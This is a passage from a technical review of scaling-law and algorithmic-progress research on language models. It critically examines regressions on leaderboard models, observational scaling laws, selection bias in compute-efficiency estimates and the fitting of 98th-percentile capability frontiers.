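| The same, with model growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone saves a constant factor of compute, while the other gains grow with compute. To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model that reached 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. On a corpus of educational web pages, the fitted gain at that budget is 1.8, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. This effect is modest compared with that of the switch from LSTMs. A hundredfold range of compute plus one larger run also cannot show that the exponents stay different indefinitely.

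Tuning may explain why earlier studies missed such differences. When Chen and colleagues gave the model with the boundary operator the standard transformer's training settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. They therefore tuned each design separately and fitted a separate rule for lowering each one's learning rate as models grow. Tian and colleagues found that mixtures of experts also need different settings, doing best in large runs with much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models. Poor tuning can also create a false difference if the baseline's settings become less suitable as it grows, which is the main doubt about the LSTM's exponent.

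Tuning everything at every scale takes a lot of compute. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public standard for comparing architectures at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, with the same data and tokenizer. In the version that needs the least compute, the new design reuses the baseline's model sizes, token counts, learning rates and batch sizes, which takes five runs. The fullest version tries four to six model sizes at each budget and searches over learning rate and batch size for each. With the paper's example of a four-by-four grid, this takes 320 to 480 runs.

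Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to reuse the baseline's settings when the new design is similar to it, but the boundary operator shows that this can be unreliable. A model that uses the operator has the same number of parameters and FLOPs as the standard transformer, yet the difference in exponents appeared only when the model had its own settings.

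## How much of the difference between released models does compute explain?

Outsiders can check how closely the scores of many released models follow compute, and how much better they can predict those scores when they also know who trained each model, when, and on what text. They rely on these comparisons because they can't retrain the models with one factor changed at a time.

### A regression on 809 models

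Mertens and colleagues did this for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. They fitted the equation

logit(sᵢ) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(Cᵢ) + δ_t + ν_j + εᵢ

where sᵢ is model i's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for random guessing, and Cᵢ is its training compute, 6ND. The period effect δ_t is the average advantage, at equal compute, of models released in period t over models from the first period, which ended in September 2023. The developer effect ν_j is developer j's average advantage over small developers. Ten larger names, such as Meta, Qwen and OpenAI, have effects of their own. Whatever remains for an individual model goes into εᵢ.

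The equation explains 53 percent of the variance in log-odds. Compute, period and developer are correlated, so the share attributed to compute depends on whether the other two are already in the equation. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages the improvement in fit from adding each one over every possible order. Compute accounts for 32 percent of the variance across all 809 models and 45 percent across the 122 models from major developers. In the full sample and three smaller ones, the developer accounts for 14 to 34 percent, the period for 3 to 10 percent, and individual models for the remaining 32 to 47 percent.

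Compute cannot explain some of the remaining difference between models, because a fine-tuned model is usually assigned the same compute figure as its base model. Among the leaderboard models with known training data, 770 derive from only 211 base models.

### From log-odds to compute factors

Mertens and colleagues convert these effects into compute-equivalent gains, as in the simple model above. For the period effect, the gain is

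M = 10^(δ_t / β_c)

For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ_t is 0.69. Dividing by the slope of 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5. On this estimate, a developer in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score. The same formula works for developers and individual models.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Compute factor |
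|---|---|---|
| Last period with first period | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek with small developers | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft with small developers | 1.41 | 60.5 |
| 90th with 10th percentile of models, within major developers | 1.27 | 41 |
| 95th with 5th percentile of compute | 2.46 | 1,321 |

The 41-fold spread is the difference between models after adjusting for their developer and release period. A difference of 1.27 in log-odds is enough to raise a score from 30 to 60 percent. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold and the shared gain is 11-fold.

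These factors are again very sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 0.6, the same period effect would imply a factor of 14. The slope varies between samples. Among major developers, it is 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it.

The factor of 7.5 also depends on which developers are in the sample. For the major developers alone, the period effect is 0.31 and the slope is 0.89, which gives a factor of 2.2. The estimated period effect is too imprecise to rule out zero gain. Most of the evidence for shared progress therefore comes from the 687 models of other developers.

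The timing is also odd, because the whole gain appears between the first two periods. The middle period, which began in October 2023, has an effect of 0.70. Models from about that date onwards have an advantage on MMLU, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to training on the test task. MMLU-Pro is a harder multiple-choice test of the same kind, so some of the 7.5-fold gain may come from practice with such questions, which Mertens and colleagues did not adjust for.

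### 32 percent of the variation, 88 percent of a top score

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the first period and 88 percent in the last. These figures are consistent with the 32 percent, because that is a share of the differences among all 809 models.

The share of variance that compute explains depends on how widely the models vary in compute. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and that recipes are unrelated to compute and shift the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the base-10 logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 1, compute explains half of the variance. If that standard deviation is 0.5, compute explains only a fifth, even though the effect of additional compute is the same.

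Mertens and colleagues calculated how much of each top model's score comes from compute by adding up the terms that produce the score. The share is 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, which scores 30.2 percent, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, which scores 84.6 percent. These shares depend on the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if one counts from a model of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Counting from 10²¹ FLOPs instead would give roughly 62 and 84 percent.

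The change from one model to the other does not depend on a starting point, so it better measures what drove progress among the top models. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole improvement, while the period contributed +0.7, the developer +0.3, and the individual model −1.3.

That result relies on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, and the 10^27.6 FLOPs in the data set come from an outside estimate on LifeArchitect.ai. An estimate that is too high would make compute look more important and GPT-4.5 look inefficient, and the results show both. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the slope stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 and the model's own effect would be about −0.5.

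Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top model, with a score of 73.2 percent. Compute still contributes the most, at +1.5. The appendix gives the total change as 2.5, but the two scores differ by only 1.8 in log-odds. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is also questionable. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and the listed 10^25.8 FLOPs match a calculation that uses all 671 billion. Using only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOPs, and compute would then contribute only 0.5 at the same slope. Such overcounting may also be one reason DeepSeek has the lowest estimated efficiency of the major developers.

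In the same regression, recipes explain most of the progress below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 percent. This was initially Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOPs, and by the end Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. The reduction in compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, while the developer effect raised them by 0.8 and the period effect by 0.7. The contrast with the frontier is partly due to how the models were chosen, since the highest scorer in a period is likely to be a very large model, while the smallest model above a fixed score is likely to have an unusually efficient recipe.

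Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from the regression because the data do not include the compute these models use to answer. With the ten models added back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

### What a developer effect contains

The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", includes the data mix, the architecture, the quality of the engineering, fine-tuning methods and the use of teacher models. These need not be secret. A developer could have a large effect because it filtered public web pages well, or because it already owned a stronger model to use as a teacher.

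Some of this advantage comes from compute that the count leaves out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then using the larger model as a teacher. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOPs are far too few to include the larger model's training, so at least part of the fiftyfold saving is compute that Nvidia had already used. Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may also be partly uncounted compute, since its Phi models learned partly from synthetic text that other language models generated.

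The equation gives each developer one constant effect for the whole period. If a developer improves its methods faster than its competitors, the equation counts that improvement in the effects of its individual models. The 41-fold spread within developers therefore includes changes over time as well as specialisation, fine-tuning and luck. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope had changed between periods and found that it rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the difference was not statistically significant.

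### Replacing the developer's name with its choices

Replacing a developer effect with the choices behind it would be more informative. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Emmy Liu and colleagues tried this for 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architectural details, such as the number of layers and the type of position encoding, along with the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in its training corpus.

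Many developers do not disclose their models' training corpus, so Liu and colleagues estimated its make-up from the models' output. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and used a classifier to sort them by type. For models whose corpus was known, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the corpus.

They then trained a predictor built from decision trees, which sort models into groups by their features and estimate a score for each group. One version used only the number of parameters and tokens, and another could also use the remaining features. Both predicted scores for models that were not used to fit them. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the tests.

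| Benchmark | Always guess the median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Across the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3 to 28 percent. On MMLU, size and tokens reduced the error by about 8 points, and the other features reduced it by less than half a point more. That comparison may overstate the effect of scale. A simple log-linear formula with the same two inputs had an error of 8.4 points on MMLU, twice that of the trees. Models in a family often share the same token count, so the trees may be able to use that number to identify the family, in which case the effect of its recipe would be counted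 as an effect of scale.

Features of the data mattered more than architectural choices unrelated to size. After a correction for the tendency to report favourable results, three common refinements of the transformer were associated with gains of only about 1.5 to 3.4 points. However, the study could not find large effects of architecture because it included only dense transformers and excluded mixtures of experts, which bring some of the largest gains in compute efficiency.

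The clearest result about data is that models with more code in their corpus did better at programming, but those with more than 20 to 25 percent code did worse on language tests. A share of 15 to 25 percent seemed the best compromise. This was only a correlation, so Emmy Liu and colleagues tested it by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixes. The results largely agreed. About 8 percent code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25 percent was best for language and programming together. Each run stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the length its learning-rate schedule was designed for, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact percentages.

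### Families that convert compute at different rates

Ruan and colleagues allow each model family to convert compute into ability at its own rate, and they do not try to explain why the rates differ. Their observational scaling laws rely on the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others, so a few underlying abilities may be enough to describe all the scores.

To find these abilities, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of their 77 base models. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97 percent. The first is close to an average of all the benchmark scores, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly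 reflects programming.

The law then has two steps:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

logit(score) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is the list of abilities of model m. Each model family f has its own values of θ_f and ν_f, so families can differ in both their starting level and how quickly they improve with compute. The second step is the same for every family. Within most families, compute alone explains more than 90 percent of the variance in the first component.

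Ruan and colleagues also express ability as the amount of compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well.

They tested the law by fitting it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks where ability seemed to appear suddenly with scale, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, predictions from S_m were much more accurate than those from raw FLOPs. They also published their formulas before the newest models came out, and these formulas later predicted the results of models such as Llama 3.1 405B well.

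This success is limited evidence about causes. S_m comes from a model's own benchmark scores, so the second step predicts some test results from others. That step works even for models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4. But a developer planning a new model has no scores yet and needs the first step, which has a separate slope for each family.

### One slope and many starting levels

Most families have only three to five models, too few for a reliable slope. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, avoid this problem by giving all families the same slopes. For skill k in family i, they write

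θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 · log N + β_k2 · log D + β_k3 · log N · log D

Only the starting level α_ik depends on the family. It captures everything the family's models share, including data quality and post-training, much as the developer effect does in the regression on 809 models. Because the slope is the same for every family, the equation cannot represent the changes in slope that some controlled experiments have found, but it can be estimated from few models.

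One model is enough to estimate a family's starting level. Maia Polo and colleagues used the smallest model in each family to predict the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks, and these predictions often had lower errors than those from formulas based on FLOPs. For some benchmarks, using the same starting level for all families also gave good predictions.

*Sloth* treats parameters N and tokens D separately because models with the same training compute, approximately 6ND, can have different abilities. The skill it labels "reasoning" depends mostly on the number of parameters, while "knowledge" depends strongly on both parameters and tokens. A third skill, following instructions, responds much more to instruction tuning than to parameters or tokens.

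### What later work has found

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in observational scaling laws is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and which allows for error in each test. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than observational scaling laws did. But the main component can't be only a measure of size, because the components in Ruan and colleagues' tests predicted results much better than size or FLOPs alone.

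Zhang and colleagues also found that, in a newer set of models, only the first component rose clearly with pre-training compute. Compute therefore seems to drive just that component, and the others must reflect differences in recipe, or noise. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) identify the base model as a common confounder and control for it when estimating abilities. Without this control, many fine-tuned versions of one popular model can look like independent evidence.

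Scores can be predicted well without a compute variable. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) filled in missing results for 72 models on 29 tasks using similarities between models and between tasks, much as online shops recommend products. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a formula's inputs cause the scores.

Slopes taken from a single model family remain unreliable. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares released models with controlled training runs. One released model, EuroLLM-1.7B, did worse than several controlled runs that used less compute. When a family's small model is this weak, the line from it to a larger model is steep, and the training recipe can appear to scale well.

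The choice of model family then affects estimates of progress, just as the slope affects the 7.5-fold figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score and estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. With the slope of the Llama 2 family, it falls an estimated 4-fold a year, and with the flatter slope of Llama 3.1, 20-fold. The uncertainty ranges, 1 to 10 and 7 to 50, barely overlap.

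In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extend *Sloth* to account for uncertainty about families. Using leaderboard data on hundreds of models, they conclude that no single curve adequately describes all families and benchmarks. They treat each family's starting level as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, which lets them give a range of likely scores for an untested model. The distribution does not depend on the models' size or training data, so the method assumes that families with more compute do not tend to have better recipes.

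## Do developers' own choices of compute bias these estimates?

Developers usually test a training recipe in small experiments, so they know roughly how good it is before they decide how much compute to use for the full run. If that knowledge affects the decision, compute and recipe quality will be correlated among released models. A regression will then attribute part of the effect of quality to compute, or the reverse. Estimates of algorithmic progress are especially vulnerable to this error because they divide the effect of time by the effect of compute.

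### A 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted the Chinchilla law with time added to it:

L = L∞ + (A/N^x) · e^(−ut) + (B/D^y) · e^(−vt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v set how fast the two parts of the loss shrink when parameters N and tokens D stay the same. The preferred version leaves out the floor L∞, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

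The data term equals B divided by (D · e^(vt/y))^y. A model from year t therefore does as well as one trained with the older methods on e^(vt/y) times as much text. The same reasoning applies to parameters, with u/x in place of v/y. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and compute efficiency grows each year by a factor of e^(u/x + v/y). The fitted u is close to zero, v is 0.038 and y is 0.030, which gives a factor of about 3.5. In this fit, nearly all the progress came from using data better. Other fits divide the progress differently, and only the total is fairly stable across them.

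Ho and colleagues pooled many versions of the equation and got a doubling time of 7.5 months. At that rate, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 doublings, or a gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this a naive extrapolation and point out that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The uncertainty range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 22.5 months, and at the slow end the gain over nine years would be only 28-fold. The version first published in March 2024 gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a narrower range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

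### Quality that the data do not record

In this equation the quality of methods depends only on the date, so all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe and adds a term ε for how far a developer is ahead of or behind the trend. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill drops the floor and the parameter term, which leaves

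ln L = ln B − y · ln D − v·t − y·ε

Ho and colleagues' regression has the same form without the last term. The term ε averages zero and is unrelated to the date. It would not bias the estimates if it were also unrelated to D, but developers choose D and may take ε into account when they do.

Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best methods, perhaps because both depend on good data engineering. Loss then falls quickly as D rises, partly because of ε. The regression therefore overestimates y, which makes the estimated rate of progress, v/y, too low. The correlation could also be negative. A developer with much better methods than its rivals might release the leading model on a modest budget and see no reason to spend more. The estimate of y would then be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

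Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation if datasets grow over time, more data helps and methods improve. The proof also requires that the correlation is not so negative that more data would appear to make models worse.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much quality varies between developers.

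Whitfill also roughly estimates the bias. In controlled experiments, which developers' choices don't affect, y is about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. If y is nine times too small, v/y is nine times too large. Because this rate is an exponent, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, about 3.

This correction is probably much too large. The 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor and the 0.04 from one without, and leaving out the floor lowers the exponent even in controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues' fit implies that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found when they fitted a formula without a floor to controlled runs. However, Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor, and they suspect that most of their models lie in a range of compute where the competing laws have similar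 slopes.

Whitfill's own algebra also implies that selection can account for only part of the ninefold gap. The regression estimates the total yearly fall in loss correctly but divides it wrongly between more data and better methods. If y is 0.37, more data explains much more of that fall, leaving less for better methods (v). With the published coefficients, v would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 percent a year, and they grew far faster than that. A negative v would mean that methods got worse over the decade.

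### From a wrong slope to a wrong gain

The same error can affect regressions on benchmark scores. In the simple model above,

logit(score) = a + b · log₁₀(C) + g · q + error

where q is the quality of the recipe. An analyst who leaves out q and fits a line by least squares gets a slope equal to the covariance of logit(score) and log C, divided by the variance of log C. To find that covariance, substitute the right-hand side of the equation for logit(score). The constant a contributes nothing, and neither does the error if it is unrelated to compute. The compute term contributes b · Var(log C), and the quality term contributes g · Cov(q, log C). Dividing by the variance gives

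measured slope = b + g · Cov(q, log C) / Var(log C)

The fraction is the d of the simple model, the amount by which quality rises when compute increases tenfold. If the regression also includes the release date, the formula still holds, but with log C replaced by the part of it that the date does not predict. Controlling for the date therefore removes the bias from progress that all developers share, but not the bias that arises when, at any given time, developers with larger budgets have better or worse recipes.

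In the regression on 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, a period effect of 0.69 and a measured slope of 0.79 imply a 7.5-fold gain. If 0.19 of that slope comes from better recipes in models with more compute, the true slope is 0.60 and the gain is 14-fold.

Even 14 is too low if average compute rose between the periods. A slope that is too steep attributes too much of the rise in scores to compute and too little to the period effect. If we ignore developer effects, the correct period effect is the measured effect plus the product of the slope error and the growth in average log compute. The last column of the table uses an invented figure, a tripling of average compute.

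| True slope | Gain if the period effect stays at 0.69 | Gain if the period effect is also corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.79 (as measured) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.00 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The bottom row shows the opposite case, where models with more compute have worse recipes for their time. An error in the slope distorts the estimate of progress more when compute grows faster.

### Compute and release dates rise together

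Even without hidden differences in quality, the effect of compute would be hard to separate from that of time, because compute budgets have grown steadily. If release date predicts 80 percent of the variation in log compute, only the remaining 20 percent can be used to estimate the slope on compute. The slope's standard error is then more than twice as large as it would be if date and compute were unrelated.

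*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how much the choice of time controls matters. On its combined capability score, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper estimates the slope k, the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), in three ways. The main method fits a line within each of three Llama families and averages the slopes. The second fits one line to all models and ignores their dates. The third also fits all models but adds a steady trend over time.

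The first two columns of numbers in the table come from these estimates, except for the last k, which follows from the published trend and efficiency gain. The third assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

| Method | Slope k | Yearly gain from better recipes | Yearly gain from more compute | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
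| All models, no date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.7-fold |
| Within Llama families | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 6-fold |
| All models, with date | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 20-fold |

In each row the two yearly gains add up to between 0.52 and 0.54 units, close to the observed 0.55. The data therefore constrain the total improvement quite well but barely constrain how it divides between the two gains. A lower slope affects the last column in two ways, since it raises the gain from better recipes and makes each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute.

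The fit without dates probably has too steep a slope, since later models have both more compute and better recipes. Once the date is included, the slope falls below the within-family average, for reasons that are less clear. Whitfill's negative correlation would have that effect if developers with better methods use less compute. Random errors in the compute figures, many of which are third-party estimates, would also flatten the slope. The family slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the difference could also be chance.

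To control for time, Mertens and colleagues also tried replacing their three periods with quarters, a straight trend and a curved trend, and the shares of variance changed very little. This supports their result about how much developers differ, but it does not confirm the 7.5-fold gain, because the slopes can differ even when the shares of variance are similar.

Nor does a time trend show that anyone invented anything, since rising budgets alone can produce one when an architecture's gain grows with compute.

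### Direct comparisons and the remaining uncertainty

One way to avoid fitting a slope is to pick a level of capability and look for later models that reached it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for ten overlapping ranges of capability, using only models that set a new record for low compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

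Such comparisons rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The method also follows only the most efficient training recipes, so it measures how fast the best efficiency achieved improves rather than how fast a typical developer improves.

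Epoch AI's 2026 review found estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year for progress that is mostly in pre-training. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review still gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. One reason is that several methods all suggest progress of several-fold a year.

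That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the pre-training estimates use data on models whose compute the developers chose and could therefore share the same bias. Patel and Han's controlled comparison, which does not have this bias, gave an estimate of only 1.57-fold progress a year. But it did not cover post-training or compute budgets above 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so it does not rule out faster progress in large models.

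This question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more computing hardware or human researchers. The model's inputs include a rate of efficiency progress, for which Tadepalli pools four estimates that imply about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The main estimate concerns the compute needed to run models, and the other three concern training. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

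### Ways to reduce the bias

Comparing models within one family holds the training recipe nearly constant, so differences in quality between developers cannot distort the slope. But the samples are very small, since the three Llama families have only four models each. Models in a family are also often trained on the same number of tokens. The slope then measures the benefit of more parameters, which may differ from the benefit of a larger compute budget divided well between parameters and tokens.

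Comparing different families from the same developer gives more data but reintroduces the selection problem, because a developer can reserve its largest budget for whichever recipe did best in small trials. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within developers, so such choices could have a large effect on the estimates.

Another option is to compare models from different years that used about the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* groups models whose compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen level, and finds capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. Measuring these gains doesn't require a slope, but converting them into reductions in compute does. With the three slopes in the table above, the median gain is equivalent to reducing the compute needed by a factor of 6, 11 or 28 a year.

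Models trained with the same compute in different years can also come from different kinds of developers. An amount of compute that only the leading companies could afford in one year may be typical of a small company two years later, or of a leading company's cheaper model. If the later developers are less skilled, the comparison understates progress. If they used a stronger model as a teacher, it overstates progress, because the teacher's compute is not counted.

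Controlled retraining addresses selection directly because the researcher, rather than the developer, decides how much compute each recipe gets. But most of the historical gain that Gundlach and colleagues report comes from extrapolating their fitted curves far beyond the scale of their training runs. Retraining therefore replaces uncertainty about developers' choices with uncertainty about extrapolation, and it can only test published recipes.

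Whitfill also suggests using an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use but not how good their methods are. Whitfill does not name one. A delay in chip deliveries might qualify, but only if developers did not spend the extra months improving their methods.

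## How is a compute-only frontier of attainable performance estimated?

Zhang and colleagues estimate a capability frontier that follows the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The frontier is meant to include the effects of both compute and recipe, so a correlation between compute and recipe quality does not make it inaccurate as a description. However, the fitting method may place the curve too high or too low, or newer models may stop following it.

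### The models behind the frontier

Most of the data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also supplied most of the models in Mertens and colleagues' regression. The leaderboard tables have 4,576 entries, and 3,663 of them include the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested models missing from the leaderboard, including some released after it closed. The table of these results on Hugging Face has about 2,450 rows.

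Each fine-tuned model is assigned the compute of its base model, so the 633 leaderboard models built on Llama 3 8B are all placed at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Near that budget, the frontier largely reflects what hundreds of people achieved with this one base model.

### Why not the best score?

The best score at each level of compute depends on how many models people tried, which makes it a poor measure of what is attainable. Suppose scores at some level of compute follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 10 models then scores 55 percent on average and the best of 200 scores 67 percent, while the 98th percentile of the distribution is 61 percent in both cases. A curve through the best scores would therefore bulge upwards wherever many people had fine-tuned a popular base model.

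The best score may also be an outlier that doesn't reflect a broadly useful method. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name begins "Benchmaxx", scores 83 percent on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 48 percent on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base reach 36 and 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several developers usually reproduce a broadly useful method, while an isolated spike may come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions. The leaderboard data include at least 47 models built on this base. Two percent of 47 is about one, so a curve at the 98th percentile can pass below the outlier.

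### The pinball loss

An ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which puts the line through the average. To put it through a high percentile, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, a standard tool from a method called quantile regression. Let r be a model's score minus the height of the curve at that model's compute. For the 98th percentile, the loss is

ρ(r) = 0.98 · r if the model is above the curve

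ρ(r) = 0.02 · |r| if the model is below it

A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total, and a model 10 points below it adds 0.002. A score above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much as a score the same distance below it.

Suppose 100 models have the same compute and five of them lie above the curve. Raising the curve by one point reduces the total penalty on those five by 5 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.049 and increases it on the rest by 95 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the curve should go up. If only one model lies above the curve, the same step reduces the penalty on that model by 0.0098 and increases it on the rest by 0.0198, so the curve should come down. With two above, the reduction and the increase are both 0.0196, so the curve stays where it is, at the 98th percentile. The reduction does not depend on how far above the curve a model lies, so an extreme outlier affects the fit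 no more than a model just above the curve.

The loss has a sharp corner at r = 0, which makes it awkward to minimise, so Zhang and colleagues round the corner off:

ρ̃(r) = ln(1 + e^(50r)) / 50 − 0.02 · r

They describe the smoothed loss as visually indistinguishable from the original except in a narrow band around zero, but many models fall in that band because they score just below the frontier. Under the smoothed loss, a model two points below the curve counts 27 percent as much as a model above it. In the example, the balance is therefore reached with fewer than two models above the curve, which puts the curve higher than the true 98th percentile. In a fit to all the leaderboard data, about 99.4 percent of models lie at or below the curve, averaged over the six benchmarks. Refitting with almost no smoothing changes the estimates at 10²⁴ FLOPs by up to 3.7 percentage points.

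### The shape of the curve

The frontier is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b · log₁₀ C)))

The curve starts from a floor y₀, which might be the score from guessing, and levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The values of a and b set where it rises and how steeply. If y₀ is 0 and L is 1, the curve is the straight line in log-odds from the simple model above, without the term for recipe quality. A ceiling below 100 percent lets the curve flatten when extra compute no longer improves the test score.

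Zhang and colleagues require b to be zero or positive, so the fitted frontier cannot fall as compute rises. They also add a small penalty on b², mainly for numerical stability, but it can change b substantially. For BBH, the fitted b is 0.37 with the penalty and 1.76 without it. Yet dropping the penalty moves the estimates at 10²⁴ FLOPs by no more than 2.5 points on any of the six benchmarks. Very different combinations of a, b, y₀ and L can produce nearly the same curve over the observed range, so the data determine the height of the frontier much more precisely than they determine b. The fitted b is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect of compute, even leaving confounding aside.

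### Estimates at 10²⁴ FLOPs

The table gives the frontier at a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, as a percentage of questions answered correctly. That budget is somewhat more than Llama 3 8B used and about a tenth of the largest in the leaderboard data. For comparison, the last column gives values from the same kind of curve fitted to the same data at the median.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile | Median |
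|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a word limit | 82.8 | 53.8 |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 56.3 | 40.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9 | 20.6 |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 53.5 | 42.0 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 42.4 | 31.5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the frontier as the level that a reasonably competitive developer can reliably reach. That description is generous, because the frontier is a 98th percentile and only 2 percent of the observed models do better. If a developer's fine-tuned models were random draws from this population, it would take about 35 independent attempts to have an even chance of beating the frontier at least once. A skilled team should need fewer, because the leaderboard includes many models by hobbyists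 and small groups. The data don't show how many fewer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier depends on which models people chose to report.

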